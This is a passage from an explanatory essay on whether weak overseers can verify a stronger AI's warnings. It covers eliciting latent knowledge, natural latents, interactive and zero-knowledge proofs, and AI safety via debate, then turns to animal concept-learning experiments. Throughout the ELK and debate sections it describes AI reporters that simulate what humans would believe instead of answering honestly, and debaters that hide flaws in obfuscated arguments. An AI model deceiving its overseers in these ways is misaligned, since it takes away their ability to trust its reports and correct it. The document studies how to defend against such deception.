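*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the corrupted sensor into a research problem. It describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to follow. The AI predicts what the camera will show under each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that puts a fake diamond on the pedestal can look as good as one that protects the real diamond. The AI must in some sense know about the fake, or it could not have predicted the video. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

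Training the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, could produce either a direct translator or a human simulator. A direct translator gives the intended answer, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer. If people were right about every easy case, the two score equally well in training. Their answers differ only when something fools people, which is when the overseers most need a warning.

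Training may even favour the simulator. The simulator needs a model of how people reason, which stays the same size however large the AI becomes. The translator has to connect human concepts to the AI's, and those connections may grow more complicated as the AI does. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for ways round the problem. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but found counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

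One proposal used a series of robberies in which the thief puts a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt the camera fails to record the screen being put in place. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the AI's internal state has barely changed. The counterexample is an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

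Christiano and colleagues also considered having AI assistants, perhaps trained by debate, teach people what the vault's AI has learned. They object that an AI able to teach all of it might take far more computing to train than the vault's AI did. They are more hopeful about people inspecting a finished model. They guess that if aliens handed us the code for a simulation of our universe, we might match it to familiar things within a few years, even if discovering its rules would have taken us tens of thousands of years.

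### Asking only narrow questions

The report covers only narrow questions, which already mean something to the person asking and have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. The system may attribute everything else to chance, or say that something "beyond your ken" has happened.

Narrow answers can still rule out a false explanation. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain influence a neuron, so that he says "seven" when asked for a random number. Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the explanation. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers facts and makes him say that Paris is the capital of France, the system must not say that he learned it at school. The overseers would not find out what had happened to Bob, but they would know that the ordinary explanation was wrong.

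An outdated concept can work similarly. If ten people catch flu at a party and the overseers explain such outbreaks by miasma, or bad air, the system should say that miasma was present, because the word refers to a real pattern. If a poisoner made the guests ill, it should say that miasma was not the cause. The boundaries are admittedly fuzzy here, since the idea of miasma is itself inaccurate.

The authors also admit that people cannot use narrow answers to distinguish noise from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand". For example, a brilliant marketer might pick a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their time to making paperclips. The authors propose comparing this viewer with versions of the same person who saw other advertisements. Almost none of those would care about paperclips, so the AI should give little weight to the one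 who does. But the AI would have to say what would have happened in many situations that never arose, which may be a further unsolved problem. The comparison can also mislead. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, sane people breathing ordinary air would be the exception, and the AI would give them little weight. The authors would therefore favour conditions like those humans are adapted to.

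For values that people have not yet worked out, the report proposes a chain of delegation. People judge only what happens to them over the next day or so, and choose whose judgement to trust after that, usually that of their slightly later selves. Whoever they choose does the same, and the last people in the chain judge the distant future. The method relies on people growing wiser along the way.

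### Ants with human advisers

Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a much stronger system may have options that human concepts barely fit. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans could not conceive of, so he imagines the memoirs of humans who serve ants. In one, the humans get such satisfaction from killing anteaters that they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. Some ants die, and the colonies have no way to understand what an anteater farm is. In another, the humans are only allowed to give advice. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against a fungus.

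Christiano's argument suggests that these advisers gave up too soon. They could have reported each infected ant as a predator, a crude mechanism like the vapour that stops the breath. Conitzer's next memoir suggests that such reports would have limited effect. There the humans lead infected ants away and keep others from following, but they are not allowed to use an antifungal drug, because the ants could not understand such an action. Many colonies still collapse. Listeners may thus understand a consequence perfectly and still be unable to carry out any instruction that would save them. They would then have to trust the adviser to act for them.

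The chain of delegation also fails, because ants do not grow wiser. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some of them travelling at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question is meaningful, since ants that could understand the options would no longer be like ants.

The analogy shows what follows if the gap is that large, but gives little reason to expect such a gap. Conitzer considers that AI might understand each subject only about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still usefully take part in decisions. He sees no grounds for confidence that this will happen, and notes that after a century people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics. But physicists can apply the theory to new cases without an intuitive understanding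 of it, just as mathematicians can reason about the tesseract without one.

### Variables that keep their meaning

Some concepts will survive translation whatever the other agent's world-model looks like, provided that certain conditions hold. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. Each explains what they see by a latent, a variable that they infer rather than observe. The theorem assumes that:

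- Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>.
- Each agent's latent, Λ, fully explains the connection between the two parts, so that once Λ is known, one part gives no further information about the other: P(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) P(X<sub>2</sub> | Λ).

Alice can then be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant, meaning that either X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> alone is enough to work it out. A latent that meets both this condition and the second assumption is called natural.

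Redundancy is sufficient because anything that can be learned from either part alone is information the parts share, and Bob's latent contains all the information they share. It is necessary because Bob might choose either X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> as his latent. For Alice's latent to follow from his in both cases, each part must determine it.

Temperature is an example. In a sealed container of settled gas, measuring any sizeable portion gives the temperature of the rest. Once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing about one portion from the detailed motion of molecules in a distant one. Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, but the theorem allows for small errors. For instance, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then 1,000 times more, and notes the more common side each time. The two results nearly always match, with an average uncertainty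 of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

If the overseers take Alice's part in the theorem, an AI that meets the assumptions can work out the temperature from its own latents, even if it has no variable for temperature. It therefore has the information it needs to warn that a tank will overheat. If the AI takes Alice's part instead, the theorem implies that any natural latent the AI uses follows from what the overseers already have. The AI can therefore have concepts they lack only where the assumptions fail. For example, people who know nothing of bacteria cannot fully explain why Alice's and Bob's coughs occur together, so the second assumption fails for them.

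Warnings often concern things that the system and its overseers predict differently, because the system foresees a danger that they do not. But the theorem requires agreement only about X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, so the two sides could settle a word's meaning in familiar cases and then use it in a warning about an unfamiliar one, where it might no longer apply. For example, a gas has no single temperature during an explosion. Wentworth and Lorell also note that natural latents do not always exist, and that agents still have to find out which words refer to them.

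### When both sides share every concept

Shared concepts would not guarantee honest answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) sets aside the problem of mismatched concepts by assuming that the AI and its developers recognise the same set of variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. It then studies training in which evaluators reward the answers they believe are correct.

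If the evaluators make mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the highest possible reward gives the evaluators' answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates them. For example, an engineer might label every program in a training set correctly but miss subtle faults in later ones. The agent could have learned to predict either which programs work or which ones the engineer would approve.

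The second result shows that a training method may produce a simulator, but not that it will, if the method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well. A method that examined the agent's internal workings, or otherwise favoured honest agents, could avoid this outcome. Friedl and colleagues also define an honest answer as the value that the agent thinks most probable, so an agent that sees a 30% chance of an explosion can honestly answer that there will be none. Overseers who want warnings would have to ask for the probability.

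Developers might instead correct for the evaluators' mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball. Evaluators watching on video thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. A developer who knew what they believed could attribute the reward to grasping rather than hovering. In the paper's model, people value an outcome by adding up the values of its features, and their feedback may not reveal each feature's value. Suppose that in every video the evaluators believe either that the ball is held and undamaged, or that it is neither. If they give 10 points when they believe it is both, the system cannot tell whether holding the ball is worth all 10 points or none. It would then not know whether to warn them about a plan that grasps the ball and crushes it.

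## Formal results on what a weak checker can verify

Evaluators who reward every answer they believe may train a system to tell them what they already think. Complexity theorists, who study how much computing power different problems require, have studied weak checkers that test every claim before accepting it. They have proved that such a checker can confirm many claims it could never have worked out alone, sometimes without learning anything about why they are true.

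### Questioning an all-powerful prover

A traditional proof is a list of statements, each following from earlier ones, that a reader checks line by line. Many true claims probably have no proof short enough to read. MIT's *The Sum-Check Protocol* recounts how Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff changed the idea of a proof in the mid-1980s. Their work led to interactive proofs, in which a weak checker exchanges messages with a prover that may have unlimited computing power and may be lying. According to Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs*, an honest prover must be able to convince the checker of a true claim, and the checker must catch a lying prover with high probability, however powerful the prover is. The checker catches lies by choosing its questions at random, so that the prover cannot prepare for them.

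The sum-check protocol, which *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) traces to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, is a good example. Consider the polynomial g(x, y) = x²y + 2x + 3y. The prover claims that the four values of g when x and y are each 0 or 1 (0, 3, 2 and 6) add up to 11. Both sides calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, though the numbers here never get that large. Suppose the checker can calculate g only once.

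1. The prover adds up g over y alone, leaving x open, and sends the result, x² + 4x + 3.
2. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed. It then picks a random x between 0 and 100, say 5, for which the polynomial gives 48.
3. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 48. It sends g(5, y), which is 28y + 10.
4. The checker puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 10 + 38 = 48. It picks a random y, say 2, which gives 66.
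5. The checker calculates g(5, 2) for itself. The answer is 66, so it accepts the claim.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 12. The true polynomial would expose the lie in step 2, so the prover has to send a false one, such as x² + 5x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two values of x, so the checker will almost certainly pick a value where they differ. At x = 5, the false polynomial gives 53 instead of 48. The prover has to defend 53 with another false polynomial, such as 33y + 10, which gives 76 at y = 2. The checker calculates 66 and rejects the claim. The lie goes undetected only if a random choice lands on a point where the true and false polynomials agree, which has a probability of at most 3/101, provided the checker refuses polynomials of too high a degree.

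Adding four numbers directly would have been easier, but the protocol also works for much longer sums. With 100 variables the sum has about 10<sup>30</sup> terms, and the protocol takes only 100 rounds. Suppose an AI reports that no setting of a power plant's 100 switches will burst the boiler. It can't prove this with a single example, as it could if it were reporting that a dangerous setting exists. If a logical formula describes the dangerous settings, the two sides can turn it into a polynomial by writing "A and B" as A × B and "not A" as 1 − A. The polynomial equals 1 for a dangerous setting and 0 for a safe one, so adding its values over all settings gives the number of dangerous ones, and the AI can use the protocol to show that this number is zero. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) bounds the chance of error by the number of variables times the polynomial's degree,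 divided by the size of the number system. With a degree of 1,000 and a prime above 2<sup>100</sup> in place of 101, a false count would be accepted less than once in 10<sup>25</sup> attempts.

An extended version of the method handles claims such as "for every move there is a winning reply". It covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Lecture notes from the National University of Singapore credit this theorem, written IP = PSPACE, to Lund and colleagues and to Adi Shamir. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. The theorem means that a checker working in polynomial time, whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the question's length,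 can verify answers to every problem in PSPACE and to no others. But it assumes a prover far more powerful than any real AI, since even an honest prover may have to add up those 10<sup>30</sup> terms.

### Convinced without learning why

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also defined zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the checker that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend insists that they are different. The man hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend has to say whether the man swapped them. If the balls were the same, the friend could only guess, with about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

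The man becomes sure that his friend can tell the balls apart, but learns nothing about how. Cryptographers test for this by asking whether the checker could have written out the whole conversation alone. He could have, because he always knew whether he had swapped the balls and therefore knew each correct answer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, anyone who has an ordinary written proof of a claim can convert it into a zero-knowledge proof.

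An AI could therefore give overseers excellent evidence for a warning without explaining the mechanism behind it. The overseers would then fail a transfer test, just as the man could not say which of his two balls matched a third. The man also has not verified that the balls differ in color, since his friend could be telling them apart by a scratch or a slight difference in weight. He cannot check that one ball is red either, because he has no test for red.

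### Debate before a weak judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed helping the checker by having a second AI system argue against the prover. Both systems see a question, and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

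One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6. She has to say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15. Her two numbers must add up to 7, so at least one is false. If she says 4 and 3, Bob points to the 3. She then has to split the range from 8 to 15 in the same way, and after two more splits she is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge tests only that number. Each split halves the range, so 100 splits would be enough for all the numbers below 2<sup>100</sup>, and the judge would still test only one.

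The ideal version of debate reaches PSPACE because of the way the turns alternate. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes one reply, she wins when there is a statement that no reply can refute. In symbols, with H for the judge's ruling on question q:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

More turns add more pairs, so the question becomes whether Alice has a statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form, with a final ruling that needs only polynomial time. A judge could therefore settle any of them by watching two perfect debaters follow a single line of argument, much as a novice can see who won a game of Go by counting the score.

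Irving and colleagues also considered a judge who doesn't know the concepts being debated. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, the two sides might agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are unique. If one side then denies that the free functor is unique, a judge who has never met these terms can still see that the denial is wrong. This works as long as the disputed step is a matter of logic. But people often reason with complex concepts in ways nobody knows how to formalise, and Irving and colleagues admit that debates about such reasoning would be difficult. A debater who relied on an unfamiliar method of weighing evidence would first have to convince the judge that the method was sound, and that might be impossible.

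### A flaw that neither side can find

Unlike perfect debaters, real ones may fail to locate a lie. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument whose fatal flaw was very hard to find, even when both sides knew that the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-argument problem.

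Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but cannot reliably tell which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise this particular trick. They found no such distinctive feature in the flawed physics arguments.

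In general, a debater can argue for a false answer by repeatedly choosing claims that would support it and have about an even chance of being true, without finding out whether they are. The chance that ten independent claims of this kind are all true is about one in a thousand, and the debater can use the false ones to defend almost any answer.

Suppose the finished argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a judge who checks ten steps at random will miss the flaw 99% of the time. A sound argument of the same length would look almost identical, and a dishonest opponent could make the same vague complaint about it. Overseers might therefore be unable to tell a true warning from a false one, or a justified all-clear from a dangerous one.

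The problem is worse when the overseers lack the expert's concepts. An expert may know the answer through a short argument that uses specialist concepts, or trust those concepts because of long experience. An argument that a layperson could follow may be far longer and have a different structure, and the expert may be unable to spot an error in it. So even if a system can reduce every unfamiliar concept to familiar steps, the resulting explanation may be too long for the overseers to check.

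Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust only arguments small enough for the debaters to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. Limiting debaters to realistic abilities reduces the power of debate from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where a prover writes out a complete proof and a checker tests it using random choices. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater can always win with polynomial work, even against an opponent who does exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form people can judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

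### Estimating where the flaw might be

A protocol first proposed in 2025 lets the honest side win without locating the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version, because the original theorem contained an error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. They continue until they reach a question that the judge can answer directly. Alice scores by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's error, and she scores more when the error is bigger.

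Suppose Alice argues for a false claim using ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that the claim is false while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again, the error falls to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing.

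Let d be the depth of the argument, meaning how many times Alice may break a claim down, and let ρ measure how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. The theorem has two halves:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, honesty earns her an average of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on nearly every question, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice chooses, some Bob can hold her average score to p/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

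Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Bob's work stays manageable if she uses only a few subclaims at a time, but each extra subclaim multiplies his work by about eight. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by a procedure that needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him.

Alice's argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. Now suppose a chain of 1,000 deductions contains one error, which is equally likely to be at any step. Each step is only 0.1% likely to be wrong, but the chain is certain to break,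 so ρ is 1,000. Alice's guaranteed score is then too small to be useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling such chains separately, with machine-checked proofs.

A warning that rests on many independent signs could therefore do well in this protocol, while one that rests on a long and delicate deduction could fail even if true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe rejecting unstable arguments as erring on the side of safety, which is correct when Alice argues that a plan is safe. But when she argues that it is dangerous, ignoring her could be disastrous, so overseers should treat her failure as inconclusive.

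### A judge who makes mistakes

The theorems about debate assume that the judge gets the final, simple question right. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the judge is sometimes wrong. They also argue that an AI's advantage is more likely to consist of learned facts about the world than of superior computation. Many computer scientists believe that a standard theoretical computer, perhaps a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any machine that anyone could build. If so, no AI is likely to solve the hardest problems in every case. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general, probably because it has learned regularities in the cases that nature produces.

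An AI's advantage over people plausibly consists of learned facts, although a system that merely thinks a million times faster than they do could still produce explanations too long for them to read. If the advantage is learned facts, overseers will not be able to check many of the AI's warnings by logic alone. For example, a system that has learned that a trembling needle means a leaking tank would need to show its overseers past readings or propose a test.

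In the model that Lechner and colleagues use, two debaters propose an answer to each of a series of questions, argue about it, and hear the judge's verdict, but they never see the true answer. They do not know exactly how the judge decides, and have to learn it from the verdicts. Let d be the largest number of wrong answers that the best cooperating debaters could be forced to give if the judge were perfect. If k of the verdicts are wrong, then for every d there are problems on which any debaters can be forced to make on the order of dk mistakes. A randomised strategy keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most 16dk.

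Ordinary learners, who see the correct answers apart from k errors, can keep their mistakes close to k when k is large. Debaters can make many more, up to a constant factor times dk in the worst case. If d is 20 and the judge errs on 1% of 10,000 questions, then k is 100 and dk is 2,000, a fifth of all the questions. Debaters may make fewer mistakes on real problems, but a low error rate among judges doesn't guarantee that the systems they train will have a low error rate about what is dangerous.

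Lechner and colleagues also found that competition between debaters can lead to more wrong answers. In one problem they constructed, debaters who each minimise their own regret can get half of the answers wrong, while a cooperating pair makes at most one mistake.

### Help from a stranger with no shared language

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), Juba and Sudan removed the assumption that the two sides share a language. They imagine that Alice is an extraterrestrial who contacts Bob by radio. Bob wants the answer to a hard computational problem. Alice could help someone who knew how to talk to her, but Bob does not know what her signals mean.

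They prove that Bob can still get the answer to any problem in PSPACE. He tries each possible interpreter, a program that translates between his messages and hers, and uses it to treat Alice as the prover in an interactive proof. A wrong answer will almost certainly fail the test, and he then tries the next interpreter. When an answer passes, he can rely on it even if he has misunderstood everything else Alice meant.

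Bob needs the test because a conversation can make sense even when he misinterprets it. Two people could talk without noticing that one of them had swapped "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise". For problems outside PSPACE, Bob has no adequate test, and Juba and Sudan prove that any method he uses will fail with some Alice who would have helped somebody else.

The search is also extremely slow, because each extra bit in the interpreter's description doubles the number of candidates. There are about a billion candidates with 30 bits and 10<sup>30</sup> with 100. Under a standard assumption, Juba and Sudan prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth in search time in general, though Juba and Vempala found more efficient strategies for some simple goals in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals Is Equivalent to On-Line Learning*. An AI that has learned from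 human writing already shares most of its overseers' language, so the overseers would need such a search only for terms the AI had invented.

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2011), Goldreich, Juba and Sudan extended the idea to goals of every kind. "Sensing" is their term for the user's ability to tell whether the conversation is achieving its goal. For example, a computer that does not know a printer's format can try different formats until a page comes out right. They prove that, for a goal the user pursues once and then stops, no strategy can work with every helpful partner unless the user can sense success.

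A warning makes sensing difficult. If the family leaves the room and everyone is well in the morning, they cannot tell whether they escaped a danger or misunderstood the visitor. The caged bird solves this because its death shows them what would have happened if they had stayed.

### The checker must be able to state the claim

Each of these methods starts with a claim the checker can already express. In the sum-check protocol, the checker must know which polynomial the prover is summing and be able to evaluate it at one point. A debate needs a question and must end with a statement the judge can assess. When Bob talks to an extraterrestrial, he knows exactly which problem he wants to solve.

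The family in 1700 could state the claim "A bird left beside the charcoal will die" and check it overnight. No protocol could have helped them verify that the gas binds to haemoglobin, because they could not state that claim. A sender can sometimes solve this problem by defining a new term using familiar ones, for instance by calling air "deadly" if a bird dies in it. The consequence a warning describes is usually easier to define this way than the mechanism.

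Even then, the checker learns only whether the claim it stated is true. An interactive proof can't show that the formula for the power plant matches the real pipes and valves, so someone has to check that separately. Someone also has to decide which dangers the formula covers, because a proof that no switch setting bursts the boiler would be just as convincing if one of the settings filled the control room with carbon monoxide.

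## Experiments on what animals can be taught

A checker that cannot yet state a claim might learn to with a good teacher. For decades people have tried to teach other animals new concepts, and occasionally to warn them of dangers they had never encountered. People who argue that humans must have limits because other animals have them rarely consider how well those animals learned when they were taught.

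### Matching one relation to another

Much of this research uses a test called relational matching. The animal sees a sample pair, such as two shoes, and chooses between two other pairs, such as two apples and an eraser with a padlock. The apples are correct because they are alike, as the shoes are. If the sample is a cup with a paperweight, the eraser and padlock are correct. Nothing in the correct pair looks like anything in the sample, so matching objects by appearance doesn't help. An animal that guesses will be right half the time.

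By 1983 the psychologist David Premack had reported that chimpanzees could pass a test of matching relations only if they had learned a simple language of plastic pieces that stood for words. *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations* (Thompson, Oden and Boysen, 1997) found that much less training was enough. Three of the chimpanzees in the study had no language training, but they had learned to pick a heart-shaped token when they saw two objects that were alike and a diagonal bar when they saw two that were different. In the matching test the tokens were out of sight, and the animals got a reward for every answer, right or wrong. They still chose correctly on 81%, 84% and 91% of trials. Sarah, a chimpanzee from Premack's language studies, scored 81%.

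A fifth chimpanzee, who had no token training, scored 53%, although he could match identical objects. *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task* (Christie and Gentner, 2014) reports that the trained animals reached the 75% pass mark in as few as 32 trials, while the untrained one had not reached it after well over a hundred. The contrast is striking, but it depends on a single untrained animal.

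Baboons need far more practice. Fagot and Thompson (2011), in *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons*, trained 29 of them without tokens. Six learned the task, and five of those could then do it with new shapes. *Sensitivity to Relational Similarity and Object Similarity in Apes and Children*, by Christie, Gentner and colleagues, reports that even the successful baboons took at least 15,000 trials. If the experimenters had stopped after 14,000, they would have concluded that no baboon could do it.

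Two hooded crows did much better. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) trained them only to match items that were the same. The crows then passed relational matching without any training on it, choosing correctly more than three-quarters of the time, according to Science News' *Crows may be able to make analogies*. Baboons are much more closely related to us than crows are, so kinship with the teacher is a poor guide to what an animal can learn. The crows' earlier training may have suited the task better.

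### A new concept, or a new use for an old one?

Thompson, Rattermann and Oden (2001), in *Perception and Judgment of Abstract Same/Different Relations by Monkeys, Apes and Children*, favour the view that the tokens helped the chimpanzees use an idea of sameness they already had, rather than giving them the idea. They describe four infant chimpanzees who failed relational matching despite extensive training. When experimenters gave these infants one pair of objects to play with and then another, the infants spent less time on the second pair if it showed the same relation as the first. They had apparently noticed the relation but could not use it to choose a match.

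In a similar test that measured looking time, macaque monkeys showed no sign of noticing when a pair had a new relation. They spent 52% of their time looking at that pair, which is close to chance, but 60% looking at a new object. Other macaques learned to choose a circle for like pairs and a triangle for unlike ones, and did so correctly with pairs they had never seen, but they still failed relational matching.

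Thompson, Rattermann and Oden propose that a token lets an animal treat a relation as an object. Two shoes remind the chimpanzee of the heart token, and so do two apples, so it only has to match a heart with a heart. This helps only an animal that already notices what the two pairs have in common. The baboons show that animals can also match relations without tokens, and looking times may not reveal everything a monkey notices. Still, the explanation fits the chimpanzee results well, and it suggests that a learner can fail a test of a concept because it lacks a good notation.

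Young children show a similar pattern. Christie and Gentner found that three-year-olds chose the matching relation 56% of the time, no better than chance, and that four practice trials with corrections did not help. Another group scored 69% after first teaching a puppet the words "same" and "different". Two-year-olds who played the same game stayed at chance. Because a child can fail at two and pass at four, it would be misleading to conclude from one failed course of teaching that a concept is out of reach.

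Sarah Boysen's work with numerals shows another way symbols can help. *Processing of ordinality and transitivity by chimps Pan troglodytes* (Boysen and Berntson, 1993) examines how well chimpanzees with number training understood order. In a later experiment, a chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. The experimenter gave that dish to a second chimpanzee and the other dish to the one who had pointed. Pointing to the smaller amount therefore got the chimpanzee more sweets, but the chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger. They chose the smaller number when numerals replaced the sweets, but went back to choosing the larger amount when the sweets returned.

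The numerals helped by removing the sight of food, which had stopped the chimpanzees from using what they already knew about quantity. Overseers could have a similar difficulty if acting on a warning meant giving up something valuable they could see. Teaching them more about the danger would not solve it.

### Do animals understand relations or only appearances?

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that success at relational matching shows less than it seems to. They accept that animals learn relations they can perceive, but think only humans compare relations by the roles things play in them, as when a child sees that a nest is to a bird as a kennel is to a dog. They also think only humans explain events by unobservable causes. If they are right, an animal could learn the instruction in a warning and perhaps the consequence, but never a mechanism such as a gas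 binding to haemoglobin.

Their main objection to the test is that an animal could pass by judging how varied each display looks, using only a rule such as "if the sample has little variety, choose the display with little variety". In *Discriminating the relation between relations*, Fagot, Wasserman and Young trained two baboons with sets of 16 pictures that were either all alike or all different. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 0 bits for 16 identical pictures and 4 bits for 16 different ones, but only 1 bit for two different pictures, which is harder to tell from zero. When the experimenters cut the sample to two pictures, the baboons fell to chance if the pictures were different but did as well as before if they were alike. The change made almost no difference to two people who took the same test.

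Penn and colleagues also re-examine Sarah's reputation for solving analogies. Later tests with geometric shapes showed that she counted how many features changed between the members of a pair, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading. She had also judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a tin opener, but nobody has repeated that result.

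In their strongest example, baboons had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and separately to sort objects into food and non-food. Experimenters then asked them to treat two foods, or two non-foods, as "the same". The baboons needed an average of 14,576 more trials to get 80% right with new pairs, so they had not carried the idea of sameness from one task to the other. Penn (2011) gives a similar example about causes. Rooks can learn faster than chimpanzees to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap, but their success does not transfer, which suggests that even a quick learner may fail a transfer test.

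Some later experiments count against the claim. *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations* (Flemming, Thompson and Fagot, 2013) describes a matching task designed to show whether baboons and people were judging variety or sameness, and concludes that both species judged sameness. Christie and colleagues used a search task instead. They hid food on one of three shelves and let apes search a second set. For some apes the food was always on the corresponding shelf, top for top and bottom for bottom, while for others an equally regular rule put it on a different level.

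Chimpanzees and bonobos with no symbol training searched correctly 45% of the time under the first rule and 24% under the second, where guessing would give 33%. Three-year-old children scored 68% and 21%. The apes therefore benefited from the parallel between the two sets of shelves, though less than the children did. Penn and colleagues could reply that an animal can see which shelf is on top. The experiment shows that apes use parallel relations, but it does not show that they can reason about unseen causes.

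Other critics accept the gap but dispute its origin. Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that relational ability is central to human thought, but attribute much of it to language and other symbol systems. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, asks whether such systems produce the whole difference. Penn and colleagues think language and culture cannot fully explain it. This matters for warnings because if symbols account for much of the gap between people and chimpanzees, new symbols might extend people's abilities further.

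It is unclear whether behavioural experiments can settle whether animals think about higher-order relations. In 2008 Penn and colleagues claimed "compelling evidence of an absence" of such relations in animals. Povinelli was much less hopeful about such tests in *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?* (2020). Any higher-order thought has to build on perceptions of objects and events, so those perceptions may be enough to explain whatever the animal does. After a study in which chimpanzees retrieved food with ropes, Povinelli and Henley (2020) wrote that perceptual relations could have explained any possible result. A test that cannot reveal higher-order thought is also poor evidence that animals lack it.

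### Rats and prime numbers

The linguist Noam Chomsky has often illustrated closed concepts with a rat in a maze. A rat can learn simple rules about where to turn, but according to Chomsky it could never learn to turn right only at junctions whose numbers are prime. He is probably right, but his claim is a guess that no published experiment appears to have tested.

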